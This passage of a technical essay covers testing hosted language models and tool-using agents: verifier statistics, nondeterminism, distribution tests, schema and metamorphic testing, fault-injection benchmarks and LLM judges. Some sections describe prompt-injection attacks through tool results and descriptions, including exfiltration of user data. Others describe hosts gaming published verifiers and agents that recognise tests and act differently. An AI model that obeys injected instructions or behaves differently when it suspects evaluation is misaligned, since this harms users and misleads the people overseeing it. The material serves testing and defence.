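| AtlasCloud | 1,878 | 1,798 | 95.74% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.52% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.22% |
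| Parasail | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.14% |

For trigger similarity, the table gives a lower bound of 73 percent instead of individual scores.

Some differences in the last column could be due to chance. InfiniAI had two invalid calls and Fireworks had none, but if their error rates were the same, both errors would still come from InfiniAI about 27 percent of the time. The gap between 99 and 87 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

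Services can differ in how many calls the model makes even when their schema accuracy is perfect. If the model's choice on each of the 4,000 prompts were as unpredictable as a coin toss, which would produce the most variation, the difference between two runs of the same service would have a standard deviation of about 45 calls. Moonshot's two services differ by 26, well within that range. Fireworks differs from the official service by 255, more than five standard deviations, despite its perfect schema accuracy. vLLM and SiliconFlow differ by 170 and 161 in the other direction. Chance is unlikely to explain these three differences, but the cause could still be mundane, such as requests that reached a time or length limit before the model made a call.

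The table also depends on Moonshot's own service being correct, and that service competes with the other hosts. In the forum thread *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a customer reported that the service handled tool definitions incorrectly, and Moonshot fixed the fault. If a baseline includes answers from before such a fix, a host that handled the definitions correctly could lose points for doing so.

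### Why a perfect host can't score 100 percent

Suppose the model calls a tool on a certain prompt with probability p. Two independent runs agree if both call a tool or neither does:

```
agreement = p² + (1 − p)²
```

At p = 0.9, the probability that the two answers match is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a host that runs the model perfectly would still differ from the official service's recorded answer on 18 percent of such prompts. At p = 0.5, it would differ on half of them.

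Trigger similarity has a similar ceiling. If pᵢ is the probability of a tool call on prompt i, a perfect host can expect a score of roughly

```
expected F1 ≈ Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ
```

If the model calls a tool with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, the similarity between two runs is again 0.82. With probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16, it is 0.73, which is also the rough pass mark that EvalScope quotes for K2 Thinking. A pass mark that low could therefore be reasonable, but to confirm this, Moonshot would have to run its own service twice and publish the similarity between the runs. The row for its Turbo service is the closest to such a comparison, but it too has only the lower bound.

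Comparing each host with one recorded answer can also rank a faulty host above a perfect one. At p = 0.9, a faulty host that always makes the more likely choice would agree with the record 90 percent of the time, while a perfect host would manage only 82 percent. The difference arises because the faulty host has removed variation that belongs to the model.

A small number of prompts adds further uncertainty. The usual 95 percent margin of error for an agreement rate a over n prompts is

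```
margin = 1.96 · √( a · (1 − a) / n )
```

For a = 0.82, the margin is 1.2 percentage points with 4,000 prompts, 7.5 points with 100 and 24 points with ten. EvalScope's sample command limits the run to ten prompts, with a note to remove the limit for a formal evaluation.

A perfect result needs a different calculation, because the formula above would give a margin of zero. If each call is invalid with probability e, the chance of seeing no invalid call in n independent calls is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a simple upper bound:

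```
e ≈ 3 / n
```

For Moonshot's 1,958 valid calls, the bound is about 0.15 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take 30,000 calls without an error. The bound holds only for prompts like those in the test, so a customer with larger schemas or longer conversations could see a higher rate.

Even an error rate of 0.15 percent matters for long tasks. NVIDIA describes K2 Thinking as capable of stable tool use over 200 to 300 consecutive calls. At that error rate, the chance of at least one invalid call in 300 is about 37 percent. The official service's true rate is probably much lower, since the Enforcer blocks many errors by design, but this can't be confirmed from the test result alone.

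### Temperature zero

The same request can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where a host always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's calculations involve a huge number of additions.

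A customer can send the same request twice and get different answers because the number of other people using the service has changed. A host processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes from moment to moment with the number of customers. The batch size determines how the processor divides up the additions, and therefore their order, which can change the result. Many engineers blamed the variation on graphics processors finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that the calculations in an ordinary run of a model give identical results when repeated exactly.

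Tiny rounding differences can determine which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that when Thinking Machines sent a thousand identical requests to a Qwen-family model at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers, which were the same for the first 102 tokens. If such a near tie occurs where the model could start a tool call, the host's workload can determine whether the call happens.

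Engineers can write the calculations so that the batch size doesn't affect the order, though this may make them slower. But a customer can't make a host do this.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that allows for the remaining differences. A verifier with its own copy of the weights goes through the host's answer and checks at each position whether the host picked the most likely token. A different token at position 103 then doesn't make everything after it count as wrong, as it could if the verifier compared two finished answers. Customers can use this method for Kimi but not for closed models, because it requires the weights. They also need the hardware, which for one standard setup of Kimi K2 is at least 16 processors, according to Moonshot's guidance.

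Temperature zero is also a poor test of how a model behaves in ordinary use. If the official service calls a tool with probability 0.9 and a host calls it with probability 0.6, both will usually call it at temperature zero. The difference appears only at the higher temperature customers use.

### Comparing distributions of answers

The alternative is to accept the variation and compare it. A tester collects several answers to each prompt from both the official service and the host, and then asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to hosted language models, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

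```
distance = similarity within the official answers
         + similarity within the host's answers
         − 2 × similarity between the two sets
```

The first two terms measure how much each service varies by itself, which solves the problem with the single recorded answer. Suppose the official service calls a tool with probability p and the host calls it with probability q. If two answers count as similar when both call the tool or neither does, the distance is 2(p − q)². A perfect host has q = p, so its distance is zero whatever p is. The faulty host that always calls the tool has a distance of 0.02 at p = 0.9, so it no longer scores better than the perfect one.

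Gao and colleagues compared whole texts, measuring similarity by counting the positions at which two answers match. To test whether two sets of answers are further apart than chance would produce, a tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected alterations such as quantization with a median success rate of 77.4 percent, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They found that the outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some services' outputs differed more from the published model's than a different model's would have.

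In a later evaluation, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and often only about 5 percent, no better than its false alarm rate. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model at reputable hosts, and concluded that differences in serving software can trigger an alarm.

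That result would be a false alarm for a customer who suspects that a host has secretly swapped the model, because the test can't distinguish a swapped model from a serving fault. But differences in serving software can also be worth detecting. vLLM's missing marker was one, and it made the model lose most of its tool calls.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method but has a similar limit. The researchers sent each host 12 short prompts, 50 times each, and asked for one token each time. They then compared each token's frequency with its probability from the official service. In a test of DeepSeek models, the official service, included as a control, passed and all six other hosts failed. One of the six, which openly used 8-bit weights, had the smallest distance from the official probabilities, although the uncertainty ranges of several hosts overlapped. The results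 cover a single period of testing and don't identify the cause of any failure.

Wu and colleagues also tested longer outputs, of 500 tokens, because a host might usually work normally but occasionally fail badly. DigitalOcean's worst runs deviated the most. On a benchmark of computer tasks, its pass rate fell from 82.6 percent in the quarter of tasks with the least model output to 13.6 percent in the quarter with the most. This would fit the idea that longer tasks are more likely to run into one of these failures. But longer tasks are often harder, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison service didn't grow steadily with length, so Wu and colleagues treat the explanation as tentative.

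The methods provide different kinds of evidence for their cost:

| Method | Requests to the host | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2,000 to 2,500 for a verdict | The texts have a different distribution |
| Wu and colleagues, short prompts | 600, of one token each | Single tokens have a different distribution |
| K2 Vendor Verifier | 4,000 | Tool calls are invalid or occur on different prompts |

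Only the last of these directly tests tool calls. Wu and colleagues point out that a host could be close to the official service on short texts and still fail at tool calling.

### The wider verifier of 2026

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with its K2.6 model in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about K2 Thinking came from customers or hosts using the wrong sampling settings. Other differences remained after Moonshot enforced the right settings on its own service, and tests of various hosts showed that they were widespread. The new verifier has six parts:

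| Part | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | The host enforces the required settings, such as temperature |
| OCRBench | The model can read text in images (a five-minute check) |
| MMMU Pro | The host prepares images correctly |
| AIME2025 | Long answers to competition mathematics problems stay correct |
| K2VV ToolCall | Trigger similarity and schema accuracy |
| SWE-Bench | The model can complete whole programming tasks |

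A host has to pass the first part before the others begin. AIME2025 is meant to catch damage from quantization and memory faults that don't show up in short answers. The test runs each problem 32 times and averages the results to reduce the effect of chance. Moonshot's own service scored 98.4 percent on AIME2025. The programming test isn't public because it depends on Moonshot's test environment.

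The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, or roughly 240 processor-hours. A host can reasonably run that before launching a model, but it is too much computing for most customers to repeat every week.

Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* reports that the company's service matched Moonshot's on this verifier for the K2.5 model. This is the company's own claim, but the paper also describes two faults that the verifier might have missed if run at a quiet hour. When the service was busy, about one in a hundred requests that needed a tool ended while the model was still reasoning, before it made the call. On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned empty answers with a success code, so customers' programs didn't try again.

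Another fault resembles the null fields in Patodiya's study. Some SDKs send an empty reasoning field as null, which the template inserted into the prompt as the word "none". The model's tool calls then became less reliable. Fireworks now removes such fields before it builds the prompt.

Fireworks also differs from Moonshot in letting customers change the temperature. It uses the recommended value by default, while Moonshot's service rejects a request with the wrong temperature. Under a strict reading, Fireworks would fail the first part of the verifier, even though customers who change the temperature have a legitimate use for the service.

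### When a pass expires

Unlike an SDK release, a hosted model can change at any time after it is tested, without a new name or version number, because the host can update its software, switch to smaller weights or send requests to different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that such changes go largely unmonitored because existing tests cost too much to run regularly.

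Their cheaper method requests one token, records the probabilities that the service reports for it, and tests whether their average over repeated requests has changed. This could detect a single step of additional training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it only works if the host reveals the probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement by searching for prompts on which two tokens are tied for most likely, the kind of near tie that makes temperature zero unreliable. At a low temperature, even a slight change in the model affects which of the two tokens it tends to return, so a customer can detect the change from the answers alone.

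A customer could run either method every day and repeat the expensive tool-calling test only when it detects a change. Neither method shows whether a change is harmful, so harmless updates would also trigger some unnecessary tests.

A change may also affect only some requests. If a host sends 5 percent of its traffic to a faulty machine, a check with 20 requests has a 36 percent chance of missing that machine. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend treating a host as a process that varies over time. They also explain that no schedule of public tests can catch a dishonest host, because it could recognize the verifier's published prompts and send only those to a faithful copy of the model. Secret prompts make this harder until the host learns to recognize them too. Customers can make it harder still by testing with prompts from their own work, which also tells them more about the tool calls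 they depend on.

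## Testing what a language model took a message to mean

The K2 Vendor Verifier checks tool calls against a schema, which can't show whether the model understood the request. A tester could compare each call with a correct one written in advance, but many requests have several good answers. An agent looking for an unpaid invoice may search by supplier or by date, use two tools or three, and word its reply in many ways. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a testing tool for agents, says there is often only a distribution of acceptable behaviors.

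Agentic AI Foundation's *Your MCP Server Works. Your Agent Doesn't. Here's Why* covers a talk by two Red Hat engineers, Wesley Chun and Calum Murray, about MCP servers whose code passes every test while the agents that use them still fail. The engineers presented MCP Checker, an evaluation framework meant to fill the gap between ordinary software tests and full evaluations of agents.

When a test has no exact expected answer, testers can check the state of the world after the agent has acted, compare runs whose results should be related in a known way, or ask another model to judge the result. All three take more work than schema validation, so it makes sense to move as many rules as possible into the schema first.

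### One rule, in prose and in a schema

Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built two versions of a fictitious bank's `transfer_funds` tool. In both, a transfer of more than $10,000 needs a compliance approval code. The "legacy" version states this only in the descriptions of its fields. The "strict" version also has a condition in its schema, which in simplified form looks like this:

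```json
"if": {
  "properties": { "amount": { "exclusiveMinimum": 10000 } },
  "required": ["amount"]
},
"then": { "required": ["compliance_approval_code"] }
```

Both versions use the same model, the same prompt and the same ledger, which refuses illegal transfers. In the demonstration, the agent tries to transfer $12,500 without the code. On the legacy path, the call reaches the ledger and the agent receives only "transfer rejected", which could equally mean the account is empty. On the strict path, a validator stops the call before it reaches the ledger and reports the missing field. The agent then copies the code from the user's prompt and tries again, and the ledger records the transfer.

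Caldeira removed the code from the first call because a capable model often includes it without help. The demonstration therefore shows how an agent can recover from omitting the code, but not how often models omit it.

The strict schema also separates internal transfers from wire transfers, which use international bank codes, and rejects fields it doesn't know. It still accepts many calls that a user would not want:

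| What the model does | Strict schema |
|---|---|
| Omits the code for a transfer of $12,500 | Rejects |
| Invents a code | Rejects |
| Mixes the fields of internal and wire transfers | Rejects |
| Adds a field that doesn't exist | Rejects |
| Sends $1,250 instead of $12,500 | Accepts |
| Swaps the two accounts | Accepts |
| Takes an amount in euros for dollars | Accepts |
| Splits $12,500 into two transfers of $6,250 | Accepts |
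| Copies the code although nobody approved the transfer | Accepts |

A tester can check the rejections without a model by sending faulty calls straight to the server. Amounts of 10,000 and 10,000.01 would show whether the server applies the limit correctly, and one run of each is enough.

The accepted calls are wrong because they don't match what the user wanted or what happened outside the message. The schema can reject an invented code only because it contains the correct one, which an agent could copy. Caldeira put the code in the schema for the demonstration and recommends that a real bank verify the approval on its server. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists policies written into tool descriptions and missing server-side validation among the mistakes behind many MCP failures.

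### Checking the final state

An outcome check tests only the agent's result, not how the agent reached it. In *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark of MCP tasks, each task starts from a fixed state in an isolated sandbox. When the agent stops calling tools, a script checks whether the final state meets the task's requirements. The sandbox then returns to its starting state for the next run.

*ComplexMCP* (2026) describes a finer comparison. It stores the state of each application as nested fields and compares the start, the target and the result by rule. The number of changes the agent has to make is

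```
T = number of fields where target ≠ start
```

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice of €5, and the agent pays €500 (a constructed example):

| Field | Start | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's balance | €1,000 | €995 | €500 |
| Supplier's balance | €0 | €5 | €500 |
| Invoice | Unpaid | Paid | Paid |
| Saved contacts | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Here T is 3, and the agent got one of the three changes right. A test should also check the number of contacts, even though it isn't part of T. Otherwise an agent could delete the address book and still get full marks for paying the correct amount.

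This check catches the unit error that schema validation misses, but it doesn't locate the error. In ComplexMCP's messaging application, an agent may have to find the recipient's identifier and unblock the contact before it can send a message. If the message never arrives, the final state doesn't show which step the agent misunderstood.

The tester also has to specify the expected result, which is easy for "pay five euros" and hard for "pay the usual amount". If the tester misreads the request the same way the agent does, the check still passes. Many tasks, such as summarizing a contract, change nothing that a script could inspect.

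### Comparing related requests

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two or more runs, so a tester can use it without knowing the correct output of any of them. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes SYNEDRION, which checks tax software by comparing how the tax changes across taxpayers. A tester who doesn't know what each person owes can still notice that the tax rises in a way no set of brackets allows.

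For the payment agent, a tester could start from "Pay Example Ltd five euros" and use relations like these:

| Change to the request | Expected change in the payment |
|---|---|
| "Transfer €5 to Example Ltd" | None |
| "Pay Example Ltd 500 cents" | None |
| A sentence about the weather added | None |
| "Ten euros" instead of "five euros" | Twice as much |

The choice of relation determines which errors the test can find. Suppose the tool expects euros but the agent always converts to cents. It pays €500 for both the original five-euro request and the version in cents, and €1,000 for ten euros. Every relation in the table holds even though every payment is wrong. The test would catch an agent that copies the number without converting it, because that agent would pay €5 for the original and €500 for the version in cents. An outcome check detects both faults.

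A relation can also fail when the agent is right. For example, an agent may correctly treat "pay by Friday" and "pay on Friday" differently because they allow different payment dates, even though they look like paraphrases. A person or a program therefore has to confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. A language model that writes the paraphrases can make this mistake thousands of times. Because an agent's behavior varies between runs, testers have to compare rates, as they do with hosts of the same model.

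*XYEval* (2026) tests whether agents follow bad advice. In its version of the benchmark MCP-Atlas, a language model receives a task, the available tools and the correct facts, and writes up to two misleading sentences. These may recommend the wrong tool, state a false premise or suggest a wrong reading of the question. The test adds them to the prompt and measures how many of the correct facts still appear in the agent's answer. Whether the agent should ignore some of these sentences is debatable, because a user who recommends a tool may want the agent to use it. A false premise is a clearer test, since the agent can often check it.

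Liu and Zhang's SGVEF-LOOP system applies metamorphic testing to MCP agents. Patodiya describes its method as "coverage-guided", which usually means choosing new tests based on what earlier tests reached.

An agent may also recover from a change that would mislead a standalone model. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi studies whether coding agents do this. Renaming a variable or reordering code can make a standalone model less accurate even though the program still does the same thing. An agent can explore the code, run tests and correct itself, so testers have to compare its finished work as well as its first answer.

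### Twelve faults in tool responses

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested how agents interpret faulty tool results. The program runs an agent on a task and records what each tool returns, then runs the agent again on the same responses with one altered. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool. A developer can add a fix and repeat the run with the same fault.

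The twelve kinds of fault fall into three groups:

| Tool failures | Bad data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Outdated value | Hidden instruction in the result |
| Server error | Two tools contradict each other | Hidden instruction in the tool's description |
| Permission denied | Answer to a different question | Made-up fact |
| Renamed or missing field | Empty result without an error | Instruction to send user data to an attacker |

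Each fault has ten scenarios and a rule for passing. With an outdated value, for instance, the agent must point out that the information may be old. Mazumder and Lia ran all 120 scenarios on five configurations of four models, at temperature zero:

| Configuration | Tool failures | Bad data | Attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 105 of 120 |
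| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calling | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Together, the agents passed 92 percent of the runs with tool failures and 92 percent of those with attacks, but only 48 percent of those with bad data. Bad data comes without an error code, so the agent has to detect the problem from the content. In one scenario, a user asks for India's most recent population figure, and the altered result gives 1.21 billion, dated 2011. Three of the five configurations presented this as the current figure. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

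Three of the four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores don't represent the best models of late 2026. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the bad-data scenarios themselves, and they treat the weakness as a hypothesis.

The fixes worked where the tool had visibly failed. With automatic retries, Llama passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three. No fix helped with outdated values, where Llama passed three or four of ten scenarios every time. A retry can't help if the tool works normally and returns the same old number. The developer would need something like a date check, which would replace part of the model's interpretation with a rule, as the strict schema does for the approval code.

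Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Mazumder and Lia reran 36 scenarios, got identical verdicts, and concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. But their two sets of results for Llama without a fix don't match. When a tool answered a different question, Llama passed one of ten scenarios in the main comparison and three of ten in the baseline for the fixes. A change from three to four after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix helped.

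### A second model as judge

A program can more easily check whether an agent contacted an attacker's address than whether a paragraph expresses doubt about a number, so testers often use another language model to judge the text. AgentCheck uses Claude 4.5 Haiku to label whether the agent noticed the fault, how it recovered, and whether it told the user about its uncertainty. These labels don't affect the scores above, which come from fixed rules.

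To check the judge, two people labeled the same examples from 96 runs. Mazumder and Lia measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two labelers agree on 90 percent of examples and chance would give 60 percent, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

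| Question | Judge and person 1 | Judge and person 2 | Persons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent notice the fault? | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| How did it recover? | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Did it communicate uncertainty? | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The judge agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it disagreed sharply with the fixed rules. By the rules, DeepSeek failed 15 of 120 scenarios (12.5 percent), while the judge labeled 55 percent of its runs as treating faulty data as correct. Mazumder and Lia suspect that the judge applies this label too often and regard its figure as an upper bound. They may be right, but the label belongs to the question about recovery, on which the judge and the two people agreed best. The rules match patterns, so they may also have missed failures that a person would recognize.

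The judge gave identical labels when it scored the same runs three times. This shows that it is consistent, but a judge can repeat the same mistake. The language model in MCPGuard did so, and most of the violations it voted for were false alarms.

A judge's score also depends on what the judge is asked to check. *XYEval* describes MCP-Atlas as using a Gemini 3.5 Flash judge to measure what fraction of a list of correct facts the agent's answer covers. By that measure alone, an answer that includes every fact on the list and adds a false one could still get full marks. A judge that reads only the agent's final message can't tell how much the agent paid. Checking the amount also requires the ledger, and once the ledger is available, a rule can usually do the comparison.

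*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya et al., 2026) audited four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including MCP-Atlas. Experts reviewed 496 tasks and disagreed with the benchmark's own evaluator on 92, or 19 percent. That figure covers all the evaluators together, so it isn't an error rate for model judges. A lead of a few points on such a benchmark may therefore reflect scoring errors.

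### When only the description changes

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which have no effect on how ordinary server code runs. A developer who rewrites one sentence of a description can therefore change how agents behave without changing the code, and the server would still pass a conformance suite.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents handle changes to their tools. It applies 11 kinds of change, based on real updates, to 123 MCP servers and runs 12 models on several versions of them. On the changed servers, performance fell by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both made more planning and reasoning errors. Because the changes are modeled on whole updates to a set of tools, these figures don't isolate the effect of wording.

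A metamorphic test could show whether the wording of a tool's description affects which tool an agent chooses. Suppose an agent has the tools `search_invoices` and `search_files`. The tester gives it the same request a hundred times, then rewords the description of `search_files` without changing its meaning and repeats the hundred requests. If the agent chose `search_invoices` 95 times before the change and 60 times after, the wording affected its choice. Repeating the test with the two tools listed in reverse would show whether their order also matters.

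Attackers can use the same influence. According to Mazumder and Lia, the benchmark MCPTox found that malicious instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against the most susceptible agent. In AgentCheck, which adapted some of its scenarios from MCPTox, agents resisted such instructions in 46 of 50 runs. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is for the worst agent in its group and the second is an average of five configurations. Still, they show that one model's result is weak evidence of how another will respond to the same description.

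Test authors can also generate whole test sets from tool definitions. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads an MCP server's definitions and writes tasks, simulated tool outputs and expected answers. Across seven sets of tools, the quality of results varied most with the complexity of the parameters, and the main remaining failure was a wrong value in an argument, which a schema often accepts. But a language model also wrote the expected answers, so if that model misread an amount in cents as euros, an agent that made the same mistake would pass.

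### Fuzzing without a grammar

The fuzzers for compilers and certificates relied on a formal structure. McKeeman's generator used the grammar of C, and the frankencert generator used the fields of a certificate. A request in English has no such structure, so any string is a possible message and no parser separates valid messages from invalid ones. A fuzzer can insert typing errors, change the language or add a page of irrelevant text, but it has no general way to tell whether the request still means the same thing.

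Test coverage is also hard to measure. *AgentAssay* proposes five measures: the tools used, the decision paths taken, the states reached, the boundary cases tried and the variety of models. Full coverage can be hard to reach even on the simplest measure, the tools used. Of 64 tools for the drawing program Illustrator, the scenarios that *Agent Seer* generated covered only about 36, or 56 percent.

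Shrinking causes further trouble. McKeeman's system deleted parts of a failing program as long as the failure remained. Consider this request, which led an agent to pay an invoice twice:

> Pay Example Ltd five euros for the March invoice unless we have already paid it.

A shrinker that checks only for a second payment would delete the last six words, because the agent still pays without them. But the shorter message is just a request for a payment, so paying is now correct and the reduced test case is a false alarm, even though the original fault was real.

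One remedy is to shrink the facts instead of the words. The tester first creates a record of facts, such as the payee, amount, unit, condition and payment history, and a program writes the request from it. The shrinker removes one fact at a time, and the program writes a new request and recalculates what the agent should do. If the condition is removed, the test no longer requires the agent to withhold payment. The record serves as a grammar, but it leaves out whatever its author didn't think of.

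If an agent makes a mistake at random, in only one run out of five, the shrinker has to repeat every attempt many times, because a single correct run doesn't show that the deletion removed the cause. McKeeman's shrinker often needed 10,000 attempts, which at 20 repetitions each would take 200,000 runs of the agent. Testers will probably have to settle for fewer and larger cuts.

### Free text between agents

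Two agents that communicate over A2A can misread each other's messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) applies fault injection to the messages between language-model agents. Testers deliberately introduce communication faults because some are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Tools such as NetEm can drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt network traffic. An agent can also misunderstand a message that arrives intact, so a test of interpretation needs complete messages that are easy to misread.

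Recorded messages can help separate the sender's mistakes from the receiver's. Suppose one company's agent writes, "Please settle invoice 12, amount 500." A tester can save this message and give it to payment agents from three other companies, each connected to a sandboxed bank. If two pay €5 and one pays €500, the message was ambiguous or at least one receiver misread it. The tester can then add the unit and rerun the test. If all three now pay the same sum, the sender should have included the unit.

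The reverse test uses one receiver and several senders. Each sender gets the same order to pay five euros and writes its own message. Here the tester knows the intended sum and can compare it with the payment. A full test of every sender with every receiver would resemble the QUIC matrix, but each cell would hold a success rate instead of a letter.

### Agents that recognize a test

These methods all assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test might be more careful than usual, or take fewer precautions because it assumes nothing is at stake. Either would make the results a poor guide to its behavior in deployment.

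AgentCheck's scenarios contain possible clues that they are tests. One asks the agent to create a file called `status_train_3370.txt` with the content `entry-train-3370-779`, an unlikely request in real office work. In another, an injected instruction tells the agent to forward data to `exfil.io`, a name that refers to data theft. Agents did much worse on the bad-data scenarios, which look more like everyday work. They may have recognized the other scenarios as tests, which could explain part of the gap. But agents may also have been trained against known attacks, and an old census figure is harder to notice than a strange instruction. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

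Comparing a clean run with a faulty one controls for clues in the task, since both runs contain them, but not for clues in the fault itself. AgentCheck lets developers use their own tasks and tools, which can reduce the clues. Mazumder and Lia recommend read-only or sandboxed servers for this, because the clean run makes real tool calls.

A metamorphic test can also look for the effect directly by running the same scenario with names like `exfil.io` and then with an address that could belong to an accounting firm. The correct behavior is the same in both versions, so a much lower pass rate with the ordinary address would suggest that the agent had responded to the name instead of the unauthorized request. Equal pass rates would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

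## When independent programs and models make the same mistake

Comparing payment agents from three companies can't reveal a misreading that all three share. Testers may think a shared misreading is unlikely when different people built the agents. Some engineers of safety-critical software made a similar assumption about ordinary programs, and two computer scientists tested that assumption in the 1980s.

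The assumption comes from N-version programming, in which several programmers or teams write the same program without contact with each other. Every version runs on each input, and a voter takes the majority's output as correct. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and notes that later interest came mostly from people who build safety-critical systems, since each extra version costs about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with them.

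### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, after Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities that came up in an earlier experiment. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other.

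Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false outputs. A program failed a run if it crashed or if any output differed from the gold program's.

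The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst still succeeded on 99 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. The difference between the two numbers, in standard deviations, is

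```
z = (1255 − 127) / √127 ≈ 100
```

A test statistic above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. Contact between the students can't easily explain the result, since programs from both universities failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and each time the same Irvine program failed too.

Some of the shared faults came from ordinary misconceptions. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and at least two students checked for only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either fault.

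The cosine fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, so programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Different mistakes can also cause failures on the same input, and *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) presents a model of how this happens.

### Objections and a reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing the experiment.

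The critics mainly objected that the students had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, judging by the published failure rates. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in one UCLA study, although that study may have used unusually difficult inputs.

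Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. But the team had counted faults in the code, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that it had tested for independence, which concerns failures on the same input.

The critics considered the task too small to allow much variety, since its specification had six pages and their own UCLA specification had 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, leaving programmers fewer choices. A detailed protocol specification likewise prevents divergent readings, but any mistake in it ends up in every implementation that follows it.

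*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson say that these programs didn't fail independently either, and that one of their own critics was on the team that analyzed the data. Two experiments on small programs can't establish how often larger ones fail together, but they are good reasons not to assume independence without testing it.

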